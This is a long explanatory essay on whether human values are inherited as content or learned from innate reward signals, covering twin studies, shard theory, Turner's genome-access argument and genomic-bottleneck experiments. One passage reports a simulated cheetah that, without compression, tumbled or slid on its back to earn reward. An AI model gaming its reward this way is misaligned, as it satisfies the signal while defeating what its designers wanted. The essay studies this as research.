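He attributes continued learning to what he calls "shaking the jar". Adults move house, change jobs, fall in love and meet new people, so they try many ways of living, at least briefly. They may discover one that suits them very well but that their upbringing had kept them from seeing or made unattractive. In the toy model, one agent in ten settled on the wrong place after a bad first visit. If half of them later returned and discovered their mistake, 95% of all agents would end up in the place that suited them, and the heritability of the choice would rise from 0.64 to 0.81.

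One reader of his essay doubted that life is long enough for this. The reader argued that the range of possible ways of living is so large that someone who starts in one part of it might need more than a lifetime to reach another, even if nothing prevents it. Early experience could fix a person's sense of identity in this way, the reader thought, as well as their language. Another LessWrong user accepted that adults keep learning but thought they usually keep what they learned in childhood, because replacing it takes the right circumstances. Byrnes himself accepts that regional accents and some childhood phobias last for life.

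A phobia can be learned in childhood and still be heritable. A commenter on *Heritability: Five Battles* suggested that some people may inherit a tendency to pay extra attention to snakes, which would make them more likely to notice something frightening about one and keep thinking about it. The phobia would then be heritable even if each sufferer could trace it to a particular event. As a child, the commenter was terrified by a rumour about a kidnapper that other children in the neighbourhood probably soon forgot. The commenter suspected that, in another neighbourhood, some other story would have had the same effect.

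### Lasting loyalties and unknown options

Some adult loyalties depend strongly on the childhood home. Byrnes cites a 2012 paper by Hatemi and McDermott, who found that the shared environment strongly affects which political party people identify with but not how liberal or conservative they are. Eaves and colleagues found in 1990 that it also strongly affects which religion people belong to. Byrnes says that people pick a party from the culture around them and often never change it. Both large American parties contain many kinds of people, and the place members find within their party depends more on their genes. If so, people have little reason to leave, because they can satisfy their inclinations without changing parties. These findings fit his account well, since the environment supplies the party or religion and an inherited leaning affects what a person does with it.

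Parents can also make a lasting difference by showing children possibilities they would otherwise never have found. Only about one American in 100,000 lives in Churubusco, Indiana, but a child who grew up there is much more likely to live there as an adult. The parents made sure the child knew the town existed and what living there was like, but they didn't make the child want to live there. Reinforcement learning researchers call the failure to find such possibilities incomplete exploration. The woman choosing lunch would have the same problem if she always went back to the noodle bar, because she would never discover how good the bakery was. By contrast, everyone has had plenty of opportunities to try dishonesty or vanity by adulthood, so parents can add little by introducing them.

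Suppose that in the toy model only half the towns have a library, twins always grow up in the same town, and everyone in a town without a library goes to the party. Identical twins' choices now correlate at 0.76 and fraternal twins' at 0.547, which gives A of about 0.43 and C of about 0.33. The childhood home now matters to what agents choose, although it has not changed what any of them finds rewarding.

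Byrnes uses incomplete exploration to explain a survey result from an online community he belongs to. Among thousands of respondents, 72% of those with exactly one sibling were the older child, although most studies find that birth order has little or no effect on personality. He suggests that younger siblings copy their older siblings' more ordinary interests, which leaves them less time to find an obscure community that would suit them. He acknowledges that this is a guess, but it would explain how birth order could affect what people do without changing their temperament.

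### From genes to traits to outcomes

Byrnes divides the path from genes to adult life into two steps. In the first, many gene variants affect basic traits, and their effects roughly add up. In the second, these traits combine to produce outcomes such as divorce, neuroticism or a career, often in ways that are not additive. He thinks the environment acts on basic traits mainly through physical influences such as food and hormones, and that culture and other people influence the second step much more than the first.

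His clearest example is serious sports injuries. Suppose that 1,000 variants each make people slightly more fond of thrills and another 1,000 each make bones slightly weaker, and that injury risk depends on the two traits multiplied together. Someone with twice the usual taste for thrills and twice the usual fragility would have four times the usual risk. Multiplying the traits also multiplies the effects of their variants, which gives 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs. Geneticists would call these gene-by-gene interactions, though the two genes in a pair may never be active in the same cell. One might affect the brain before birth and the other the ankles during adolescence. Each pair's effect would be too small to detect, but together the pairs would affect twin correlations. Fraternal twins share about half of the variants but only about a quarter of the pairs, so they would be less than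 half as alike as identical twins. Byrnes believes that this pattern is common for adult personality.

Different traits, even opposite ones, can also lead to the same outcome. People may dislike an activity because it stimulates them too little or too much, and either way they will avoid it and get less practice. Results can suffer when a learning rate is too high or too low. A marriage may end because a partner was unfaithful or because a partner was depressed. Some people seek company to be loved and others to be feared. So two people can hold the same value because of quite different inherited traits, and they would get the same score on a questionnaire.

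This map helps explain why researchers rarely find a simple connection between a gene and a value. But Byrnes can't yet say which traits belong in the middle, and he would like genetic research to identify them. Until it does, the map only outlines an explanation for the heritability of conservatism or piety.

### How rewards might become principles

Shard theory describes the learning in more detail. As Pope explained it to Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the brain builds most of its knowledge by constantly predicting what it is about to sense. Simple innate circuits produce reward in response to events such as a smile or the taste of sugar. Events that regularly precede a reward become rewarding too, as a sound does for a dog that always hears it before a treat. A few innate rewards can thus give rise to many learned ones. The resulting values are tied to the situations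 in which they formed, so a person needn't have a single goal that covers them all.

Pope thinks values affect both which plans come to mind and how people rank them. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building will first imagine firefighters rescuing her. They won't need to consider and reject a plan that gets her out by blowing up the building.

This still doesn't explain why people endorse some of their learned preferences as principles. Pope argues that other people encourage some preferences and discourage others, and that people also apply their preferences to themselves. Most people would object to a pill that made them less kind, but not to one that made them better at one programming language than another. Byrnes puts more weight on admiration. A child who admires someone will start to like what that person likes, and may come to believe that it is objectively good. Both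 explanations easily account for differences in principles between cultures. But they can explain heritable differences within a culture only if genes also affect whom people admire or whose approval they care about, and Pope and Byrnes offer at most a sketch of how that would work.

Filan pressed Pope on religion. A strong innate response to sugar could explain why someone loves ice cream, but it is harder to see how any innate reward could make separated twins go to church equally often. Pope agreed that this was one of the harder cases. He suggested that people may differ in how rewarding they find awe. Someone who finds it very rewarding might become devout in a religious community, or spiritual without being religious in a secular one. He expected genes to have much less influence on which religion a person belongs to, as Eaves and colleagues had found. His suggestion assumes that an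 innate circuit can detect awe, which is more plausible than a circuit that detects an abstract belief because awe is a basic emotion.

### How much the genome has to supply

Supporters of this view disagree about how elaborate the innate part is. Pope and Turner called it "crude", but Byrnes guessed that describing the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program), and that describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The contrast is plausible, since people have only about 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also supports a detailed innate part. It proposes that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex, so that an animal learns exactly what it needs for its way of life. With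 enough of these signals, the view comes close to Miller's many specialised adaptations, except that the adaptations would direct learning instead of containing the values.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives reward a smaller role. It describes values as mainly linguistic concepts that people learn without reward, largely through language. On this view, the concepts affect behaviour only later, when they become connected to innate reward signals. This would explain how someone can understand and discuss an ideal such as justice before caring much about it. The essay describes itself as speculative and probably wrong in many respects.

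Genes might also produce differences in values without affecting reward. A commenter in the exchange with Miller compared the brain to modern AI systems, which have many settings that balance curiosity against other aims and control how fast they learn. The commenter thought that strong curiosity combined with late puberty could alone explain much of the variation in aptitude for science. Pope mentioned similar influences, including an innate tendency to look at faces, the distances between brain regions and the amount of random noise in nerve cells. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that the body could matter too, because a small, weak child has more reason to fear aggressive people and so could learn to be more anxious than a stronger child with the same reward function. Behaviour geneticists have measured the heritability of some learning settings, such as how steeply people discount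 delayed rewards.

Differences in reward and in learning should affect values differently over a lifetime. If two people have the same reward function but one is more curious, the curious one will find what suits them sooner, but the other may catch up. Differences in curiosity should matter most in youth and for unusual ways of life, while differences in reward should become more visible with age. This holds only if the slower learner can still change. The commenter who stressed learning settings also noted that brain regions tend to become fixed one after another as they mature. If that makes early lessons hard to replace, inherited differences in learning could leave permanent differences in values, and the learn-then-get-stuck story would be right more often than Byrnes thinks.

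## The case that heritability cannot decide between them

Identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins, but Miller and Byrnes both expect this, so it can't settle which of them is right. Supporters of the third position hold that no heritability figure could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, population geneticists' methods for assessing heritability give no information about the causal mechanisms by which an individual develops a trait.

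### Genes that act through other people

Heritability includes every path from a genetic difference to a difference in outcome, even one that runs through other people's reactions. In Jencks's imaginary society, red hair lowers test scores only because people mistreat red-haired children, but the resulting differences in scores still count as heritable. In a more ordinary example from Byrnes, some children are born strong-willed, their parents respond by being stricter and less affectionate, and this makes the children anxious decades later. Byrnes doesn't believe the last step, but if it were true, the anxiety would be heritable, and a twin study would be correct to attribute it to genes.

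Values could become heritable in the same way. If adults tend to put tall boys in charge, and being in charge teaches people to approve of authority, then gene variants that make boys taller will correlate with approval of authority. Neither Miller's view nor Byrnes's fits this case, because the tall boys need not have inherited an attitude to authority or an unusual reward function.

DNA studies can remove some of these indirect paths. A polygenic score adds up a person's gene variants, weighting each by its association with a trait. Byrnes quotes figures from Turkheimer's book for a score that predicts how much education people get. It explained 13% of the variation among unrelated people, but only 3% after researchers controlled for the parents' DNA. For height, the same correction reduced the figure only from 34% to 28%. Much of the education score's success therefore seems to come from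 differences between families, such as wealth, rather than from a person's own variants. But comparisons within families can't remove every path through society, because a prejudiced school would still treat a red-haired girl differently from her dark-haired sister.

### Values that everyone shares

The philosopher Jonathan Kaplan (2006) describes research into how genes, environments and other resources produce nearly universal outcomes, such as the ability to use language. Twin studies can't do this kind of research because they explain variation, and these outcomes, like the number of arms people have, vary little.

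Many values are nearly universal. Almost everyone would rather be liked than hated and would refuse to burn a stranger alive for a small payment. A questionnaire about these values would be useless in a twin study because nearly all the answers would be the same.

Twin studies also can't detect the effects of experiences that everyone has. Almost every infant who survives has been fed, held and talked to. This care may be essential to becoming a decent adult, but it can't raise the estimate for the shared environment (C) if all the families in a study provide it. Byrnes points out that something that happens to virtually everybody can have a large effect while C stays at zero. So twin studies can't show whether ordinary decency comes from genes, early care or both.

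This seriously limits what we can learn from twins about giving human values to an AI system. Its designers mostly want it to have the values that nearly all people share, such as not wanting to hurt others. They care much less whether it resembles a conservative or a liberal, but that is the kind of difference that twin researchers can measure.

Studying the few people who lack a common value would help only a little. In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna point out that it is easier to find genes that break a complex system than genes that make it work. For example, a single mutation can cause severe intellectual disability, but no single mutation creates a genius. A faulty rubber ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, but learning that would not teach an engineer how a shuttle flies. Similarly, if geneticists found a mutation that left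 people without compassion, they would know that compassion needs the normal version of that gene, but not how compassion develops.

### What sets a culture's average

Twin studies within one culture also miss whatever raises or lowers that culture's average, as tailcalled pointed out to Miller. Suppose two equally large countries have the same mix of genes, but average religious devotion is 8 in one and 3 in the other (the numbers are invented). Within each country the variance is 4, half associated with genes and half with the non-shared environment. Researchers running a twin study in either country would find A = 0.50 and C = 0, and might conclude that upbringing has no effect on devotion.

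If the researchers combined the two countries, the average would be 5.5. Each country's average is 2.5 away from this, which adds 2.5² = 6.25 to the variance and brings it to 10.25. Twins grow up in the same country, so the added variance counts as shared environment. Although nobody's genes or beliefs have changed, A is now 2 / 10.25, or about 0.20, and C is 6.25 / 10.25, or about 0.61.

Twin researchers have rarely made such wide comparisons. Uchiyama and colleagues report that 94% of the twin pairs in the meta-analysis by Polderman and colleagues came from Western populations. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia supplied almost 60%. Only 2% came from outside the West and northeast Asia.

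Uchiyama and colleagues also argue that heritability will usually be higher in culturally uniform societies, because people there have been taught more similar things. Their best example is reading. In Australia, where compulsory reading lessons start in kindergarten, the heritability of reading and spelling scores was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 a year later. In Sweden and Norway, where lessons start in first grade, it rose from 0.33 in kindergarten to 0.79 in first grade. Before Scandinavian children started lessons, their scores depended heavily on how much they read at home. School gave them all similar teaching, so more of the remaining variation was associated with genetic differences.

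A common practice can lower heritability by cancelling the effect of a genetic difference. If everyone in a sunny country starts wearing sunscreen, pale skin will matter less to the risk of skin cancer, and the heritability of skin cancer may fall even though people now behave more alike. New freedoms can raise heritability. The heritability of how many children people have rose in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, probably because a wider range of choices had become acceptable. A heritability of 0.4 for piety would depend partly on how much choice people had about religion where researchers measured it.

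### Experiences that are heritable

Genes also affect which experiences people have. Sociable teenagers, for example, are more likely to join a church youth group and to stay in it. Suppose that half the variation in the time teenagers spend in such groups is associated with genetic differences, and that this time explains 64% of the variation in how religious they are as adults. If genes affect religiosity in no other way, its heritability will be 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, even though these teenagers inherited sociability and learned their faith entirely from the group.

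This is why the LessWrong essay *If everything is genetic then nothing is genetic* criticises people who treat heritability as an alternative to explanations in which one trait or behaviour causes another. The youth group caused the faith, even though the faith is heritable. Someone who believes that all religious conviction comes from experience can accept a heritability of 0.32, as long as they also accept that people are born with different temperaments.

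### Turkheimer's board of pins

Even if these arguments are right, each value may still have definite causes that a heritability figure doesn't reveal. Turkheimer makes the stronger claim that "individual differences in complex human characteristics do not, in general, have causes", whether genetic or environmental. He means that development combines so many genes and events that no single one has a systematic effect anyone could trace.

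Turkheimer's model is the Galton board, a toy in which balls bounce down through rows of pins into bins. He asks what causes some balls to land in the fifth bin from the left, and answers that nothing does, because those balls have essentially nothing in common. He thinks divorce is like this, whereas mumps has what he calls an essence, since everyone who has it carries a particular virus. His book, excerpted in Psychiatry at the Margins, calls the heritability of things like divorce "outcome heritability". It arises even though the genes contain no representation of the outcome.

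Turkheimer and Kaplan tested this idea with simulated boards on which each pin tended to send the ball one way or the other. The pins stood for a person's gene variants, and each board got a single ball because people have only one life. As Turkheimer explains, a pin that slightly favours the left may send the ball to another that strongly favours the right, so it is unclear whether the first should count as left-leaning. He and Kaplan searched for associations between pins and bins, as geneticists do with variants and traits, and found some. But the size and direction of these associations had almost no relation to which way the pins pushed, so the researchers couldn't trace the effect of any pin. The outcome was still heritable, since balls dropped down two identical boards were much more likely to land in the same bin than balls dropped down boards that shared half their pins.

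Byrnes thinks Turkheimer gives up too soon. If development were this chaotic, he argues, identical twins raised apart would not be as similar as they are, and genetic effects on many traits would not be mostly additive. The simulation partly addresses this objection, since identical boards do make similar outcomes more likely, but the objection also depends on how similar the outcomes are. If each pin on a ten-row board were randomly assigned a side and sent the ball that way 80% of the time, the final positions of balls on two identical boards would correlate at only about 0.17. At 90%, the correlation would be about 0.40, still well below the 0.60 or more for conservatism among identical twins in Australia.

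The correlations are low because balls that have bounced apart meet different pins from then on. Tilting the board would keep them closer together, because it would push them the same way in every row. An innate reward function that acts throughout life would work like a tilt, and so would an adaptation that develops in any normal environment. The similarity of identical twins is therefore a reason to prefer either Miller's or Byrnes's view to a very chaotic account of development, but it doesn't help us choose between them.

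Turkheimer could reply that real development is more complicated than a board of pins, and his claim is more convincing in a weaker form. One of his readers objected that causes don't cease to exist because they are too complicated to measure. That seems right, but geneticists still can't trace them. Turkheimer (2016), in *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later*, pointed out that general findings of genetic influence replicate well, while more specific claims about what genes do in development have not. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, he calls researchers' ignorance of how genetic differences produce differences in behaviour the "mechanism gap".

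### Predictions on which the two views differ

Researchers who want to decide between Miller's view and Byrnes's need evidence of other kinds. The two views lead to different expectations on at least four points:

1. **Whether genes can act on learned concepts.** Miller thinks evolution can build a brain that reliably comes to fear death, while Pope and Turner think genes must work through cues that simple innate circuits can detect, such as a smile. An innate response to an abstract idea that didn't depend on any such cue would be strong evidence for Miller.

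2. **Whether inherited learning parameters account for inherited values.** If people learn their values from innate rewards and learning parameters, then the genetic differences behind their values should largely overlap with those behind traits such as patience, curiosity and sensitivity to reward. If genes shape content more directly, much of the genetic variation in values should remain after researchers have allowed for these traits. A large remainder would count against Byrnes only if the researchers had measured the right traits, which he can't yet name.

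3. **Whether content follows genes or surroundings.** Imagine identical twins with an inherited liking for order and authority, one raised in a traditional monarchy and the other under a communist government. If they learn what to value, each may come to defend the authorities they grew up with, and their opinions on property and religion may be opposite. If genes shape the content itself, they should agree on more than a general respect for authority. The finding that people's party and religious affiliation depend strongly on their childhood home fits the first prediction, but Miller could say that evolution shaped the underlying loyalty and left its object open.

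4. **How much people with the same genome differ.** Learning from reward can magnify small accidents, like the bad first visits in the model of the party and the library. Byrnes's view therefore allows identical twins to differ considerably, above all in values that depend on finding an unusual community or way of life. On Miller's view, they should differ less in values that selection has shaped to develop reliably. The amount of difference alone won't settle the matter, because chance events in the growth of the brain could also make twins differ in values that owe little to learning. It would be more informative to know which values differ and whether the twins' experiences explain why.

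## Whether genes can reach learned concepts

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (July 2022), Alex Turner doubts that genes specify the content of values, mainly because he can't see how they could locate that content in the brain. His main example is the fear of death. People often combine this argument with a separate one, that the genome is too small to describe a brain, but the two have different weaknesses.

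### Turner's argument

People have to learn the concept of death. Turner believes that they probably store it in the cortex, whose connections probably start out random. If so, no one can predict which cells will represent it. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person, and the cells for a single idea should vary much more. Genes therefore have no fixed place to connect a detector for thoughts of death, so they can't build a circuit that makes those thoughts produce fear.

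By the same reasoning, Turner rules out innate detectors for thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner or about another person's higher status. He accepts that genes influence all these thoughts, since they help build the whole adult brain. He denies only that genes can single out one learned concept in advance and attach a reaction to it. AI designers influence a system's concepts indirectly in a similar way when they choose its training method and data.

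He makes an exception for the senses. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers reward.

Turner sets out three possibilities. The genome may have overcome the obstacle in a way that AI designers could copy, it may have done so in a way they can't copy, or it may be unable to address most interesting human thoughts directly. He argues for the third. The first two differ only in what they imply for AI, so the question about human values is whether the genome has overcome the obstacle.

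Genes might have reached learned concepts if those concepts formed in predictable places relative to one another. In sighted people, the first visual area of the cortex learns to detect edges and later areas learn to detect shapes. The concept of a person might then reliably form at a certain distance from these areas, where an inherited circuit could check for it. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person must be somewhere else. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss it, yet blind people also care about others.

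This is good evidence that people can come to care about others without such a circuit, so the circuit is less needed to explain why people care. Sighted people could still have one, because caring could have several causes.

Turner allows that evolution might have found another kind of detector. He first put the probability that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022, partly because of an old dispute about instinct. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate. His critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and complained that the word "innate" adds nothing to our understanding of development. Lehrman's complaint is useful advice for researchers, but it seems a weak reason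 to lower the probability. A chick that has practised in the egg can still peck before it has ever seen food, and Miller already believes that adaptations need a normal environment to develop.

### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possible forms and so holds 2 bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing even one bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

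A full description would need much more, because it would have to specify which cells each synapse connects. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the wiring of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold. Alexei Koulakov, one of the researchers, says in ScienceBlog's *AI Scientists Unlock Nature's Data Compression Secret* that the cortex could store 32 years of high-definition video and the genome about one hour.

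Unlike a human, the roundworm *C. elegans* could inherit a complete list of its neural connections. It has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that heredity can't fully specify a nervous system's wiring. That would follow only if the wiring had no pattern that a shorter description could capture. A few lines of code can print a trillion digits of pi, and the rule "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. A genome of 6.2 billion bits can specify at most 2^6,200,000,000 different brains. That is a tiny share of all possible wirings, but evolution needed to find only a few that worked.

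An inherited detector needn't be large. The worm's whole wiring table would take about 11 kilobytes, or 0.0015% of the human genome. The genome has room for many circuits of that size, so lack of storage can't prevent genes from building a detector for thoughts of death. Turner's problem remains, because the detector would still need something to connect to.

### A genome for artificial networks

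Shuvaev and Koulakov work at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory with Anthony Zador, who named the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". The team tested whether a short description can contain a skill. A large artificial neural network performed a task, and a much smaller network served as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help real nerve cells find one another. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them.

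The researchers trained the large network for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They rebuilt the large network from the small one's output and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the image tasks. They then measured how well a newly built large network performed before training it.

One task was to recognise handwritten digits. A large network with 636,010 adjustable numbers reached 98% accuracy through ordinary training. A small network with 1,973 numbers, 322 times fewer, generated a large network that scored 94% immediately. With 1,038-fold compression the score was still 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the connections, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the skill depended on how the connections were arranged.

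Harder tasks gave similar results. For colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, a newly built network played almost as well as a trained one even at about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated cheetah ran well from the start, although the compression was only 4.9-fold. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%.

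Shuvaev and colleagues don't claim to have modelled evolution realistically. In their procedure, what one generation learns directly changes the genome of the next, which doesn't happen in animals. They also compressed their networks far less than the 400,000-fold that Koulakov estimates for the human brain. Even so, the experiments make it hard to argue that a small genome can provide only simple innate abilities.

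But they don't solve Turner's problem. Every image pixel and every input from the cheetah's joints had a fixed label. This is like the eye, for which Turner makes an exception. The small network never had to find a concept that the large network had learned and stored in an unpredictable place.

The experiments also suggest which parts of a skill are worth inheriting. The team took networks trained on the photographs and retrained them to read house numbers. When only the first of nine layers was inherited through the compressed genome, the network reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 rounds of training, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied that layer directly. Inheriting the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to have contained features useful for many images, whereas the last layers were specialised for the original categories.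 If brains are similar, inherited perception would help a child almost anywhere, but inherited opinions about particular things could hinder the child in a new environment.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) combined inherited wiring with later learning in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They trained networks to read a stream of 0s and 1s and report whether the last N digits, with N up to 40, contained an odd number of 1s. Each network was a chain of identical modules. A small "genomic" network generated the connections between modules, and ordinary training set the outputs. A chain for all lengths from 2 to 40, with 80 neurons per module, has 38 × 80² = 243,200 connections between modules. The genomic network generated such connections with orders of magnitude fewer trainable numbers than direct training needs. When the modules were small, the resulting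 networks also withstood random disturbance better.

### Reaching a concept without knowing its place

Turner's argument assumes that an inherited circuit can respond to a concept only if genes specify in advance where the concept will be. In the discussion that followed, his critics suggested several ways a circuit could respond to a concept without that specification.

One commenter argued that evolution built circuits for fear, hunger and other bodily states before the cortex appeared, then connected the cortex to them. On this account, as the cortex learns about the world, it also learns to predict signals from the body. This links its concepts to the older circuits as they form, so genes don't need a way to locate those concepts afterwards. The commenter pointed out that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off a fear reaction in the body.

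Turner asked how anyone knew that this gives genes access to abstract concepts. The example shows that learned concepts can set off old reactions, but people could have learned that connection from ordinary experience. Someone who knew the weapon was a stage prop would probably feel no fear, even though their genes were the same.

Another commenter proposed that a genome could pick out a concept by example. It might contain a compressed description of a few pictures of trees. Once the brain had learned about the world, some process could find the cells that responded most strongly to those pictures, wherever those cells were. For death, the examples might be what follows severe illness, what resembles dreamless sleep, and what leaves other creatures unable to act. The description could be rough, as long as it picked out the right concept from those the person had learned.

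Critics of this proposal replied that cultures have very different ideas of death, and that adults often have to explain to children that a dead person isn't asleep or far away. They also thought people could come to fear death without any special circuit, because death would end almost everything else they want. The commenter answered that the core of the concept varies little, since everyone understands that a dead lion can't attack. Turner agreed that such a mechanism was possible in theory but thought it would probably fail in practice. Severe illness and the inability to act are learned concepts too, so a genome that used them as examples would first have to locate them.

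The proposal works better if the examples are things that simple circuits can detect. One suggestion was that genes could build a circuit that detects faces and stores the one a child sees most often in early life, usually that of a parent or, for an adopted child, an adoptive parent. Turner accepted that genes could do this, but denied that it would locate the concept of "family". He is right that it would not, but a child who formed a lasting attachment in this way would still have acquired a value with the help of an inherited circuit, and the object of that attachment would depend on who was there.

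In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes gives a more general account of how this could happen. He divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with random connections. The "Steering Subsystem", made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, contains circuits that genes specify. He faces the same problem as Turner, because a person's idea of being insulted is an unlabelled pattern in the Learning Subsystem, yet it has to trigger an innate reaction in the Steering Subsystem.

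His solution is to put predictors between the two parts. An innate circuit detects something simple and sends a signal, such as fright. A predictor receives inputs from the cortex and learns which patterns usually come just before that signal. Eventually these patterns alone can activate the predictor, and the innate circuits react as if the cue were present. Genes have to specify the cue, the signal and the predictor, which can all have fixed places, but the concept can form anywhere in the cortex that sends inputs to the predictor.

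This works much like the commenter's tree pictures, except that the examples come from the person's own life. Byrnes suggests that the cues include simple visual rules in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, and that some of the predictors are in the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. He calls the account a sketch. The account explains how an idea such as an insult could acquire emotional force, but researchers have not yet shown that particular social emotions develop this way.

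### How a child might learn to fear snakes

Snakes are a good test case because fear of them is common and has an obvious survival benefit that natural selection could have favoured. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that people have a special mechanism that connects snakes with danger more readily than it does flowers or geometric shapes. If so, people should learn to fear snakes faster, lose the fear more slowly, and keep it even after being told that nothing bad will happen.

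Later experiments mostly failed to confirm these predictions. Researchers rarely found faster learning, most of the studies that found slower loss of fear came from one laboratory, and instructions do change the fear. But people seem to pay special attention to snakes without having learned to. At 6 to 9 months, infants' hearts slow down more when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, which is a sign of interest rather than fear.

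A toy calculation shows how inherited attention could lead to a learned fear. Suppose that a girl meets a snake on a garden path and her father screams, which triggers an innate fright signal of 1. Two patterns are active in her cortex, one for the snake and one for the path. The predictor gives each pattern a weight, starting at 0, and its prediction is the sum of the weights of the active patterns. After each event, every active weight changes by the usual learning rule:

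change in weight = learning rate × (signal − prediction)

With a learning rate of 0.25, both weights rise to 0.25. The girl then walks along the path ten times without a snake or a fright, so the weight for the path falls to about 0.01, while the weight for snakes stays at 0.25. After three such frights, each followed by ten quiet walks, the weight for snakes is about 0.57 and the weight for the path is below 0.01. If someone now mentions snakes at dinner, the thought alone produces more than half of the original fright signal. Her genes have not specified which cells represent snakes, and the predictor would have worked as well if the pattern had formed elsewhere.

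Now suppose some children inherit the extra attention to snakes that could make a learned phobia heritable, and that it doubles their learning rate for the snake pattern. A single fright then raises the pattern's weight to 0.50, nearly as high as three frights would at the normal rate. This would explain why phobias of snakes are more common than phobias of electrical sockets, even if people learn both in the same way. In Byrnes's own account, the brainstem similarly directs attention and changes the speed of learning.

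Both sides could claim this example. Miller could call the girl's fear of snakes an evolved adaptation that develops reliably in a normal environment, while Byrnes could say that she learned it from an innate signal. They would still disagree about what happens in an unusual environment. If her father screamed at butterflies and calmly picked up snakes, Byrnes would expect her to become afraid of butterflies. If the fear of snakes is itself an adaptation, she should still be at least somewhat wary of snakes.

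Death is a harder case because it has no single appearance that an innate circuit could detect. But children often encounter death alongside things such a circuit might detect, such as crying relatives or signs of pain. Predictors could link the innate reactions to these things with the idea of death, and adults can also work out what they would lose by dying. So the fact that nearly everyone fears death is weak evidence of an inherited detector for it. For political and religious ideas, the innate signals are harder to identify, and the chain of learning would have to be longer.

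### Does the cortex start out random?

Turner's argument is simplest if the cortex learns from scratch, although he thinks its conclusion could hold even if it doesn't. Miller objected that the evidence contradicts this assumption, citing research that found heritable differences throughout the human cortex in myelination, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals along nerve fibres. Turner replied that genes can influence which areas get insulation without building a circuit that recognises dogs or controls how boldly someone flirts. He seems right on this point, since insulation affects how signals travel and doesn't by itself determine what they represent.

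Genes also influence the layout of the brain's connections. *A data-driven framework linking the connectome to spatial gene expression gradients* (2026) describes gradual changes in gene activity across the mouse brain that match major features of its large-scale wiring. This fits an old theory that growing nerve fibres find their targets by chemical labels. In people, genes may also affect general settings of the wiring process. *Brain wiring economics, network organisation and population-level genomics* (2025) used simulated brain networks in which long connections carry a penalty. A higher polygenic score for cognitive ability was associated with a weaker penalty and more random wiring, although the effect was small.

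General rules like these probably don't explain all of the brain's layout. *Coming up short* (2025) reports that models built on simple wiring rules fail to reproduce the human brain's long-range connections accurately. Genes may guide these connections more specifically, or the models may be missing an important rule. Either way, learning from scratch is compatible with an inherited plan of which regions connect, so the important evidence is about the local connections within a region.

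Local connections are much harder to study. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* (2026) explains that a synapse is about a thousandth of a millimetre across, while a single neuron's branches can extend for centimetres. Experiments on local wiring have produced varied and controversial results.

A brain's wiring can contain an ability even if individual connections start out random, so proving that they do wouldn't settle whether genes can reach learned concepts. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who simulated evolution acting on the probability that one type of cell connects to another. Networks built from these probabilities could perform basic computations and control movement before any learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a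 version of the genomic bottleneck in which the genome stores a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed one. Two brains built from such a genome would have different connection strengths but could share the same innate skill.

We therefore need to know what an animal's brain can do before the relevant experience. For example, a rat's hippocampus, a region beneath the main cortex, contains cells that become active when the rat is in a particular place. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that these cells form a map the first time a pup explores outside its nest, so the ability to make maps appears to be innate. But the rat forms a new map in each new environment, so it must learn what each map contains.

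## Inherited differences in patience, reward sensitivity and learning

Byrnes's view predicts a large overlap between the genes behind people's values and those behind their reward functions and learning parameters. For this to be true, the parameters themselves must be heritable. The evidence that they are is good for patience, and weaker for sensitivity to reward, risk tolerance and speed of learning. There is much less evidence about the overlap with values.

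### Patience

Psychologists usually describe delay discounting, the loss of value that comes with waiting for a reward, with this formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now. The discount rate k is higher in impatient people. For someone with k = 0.01, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 100 / 1.3, or about 77 dollars today. For someone with k = 0.05, it is worth 100 / 2.5 = 40 dollars. If both could have 50 dollars now instead, the first would wait for the 100 dollars and the second would take the 50.

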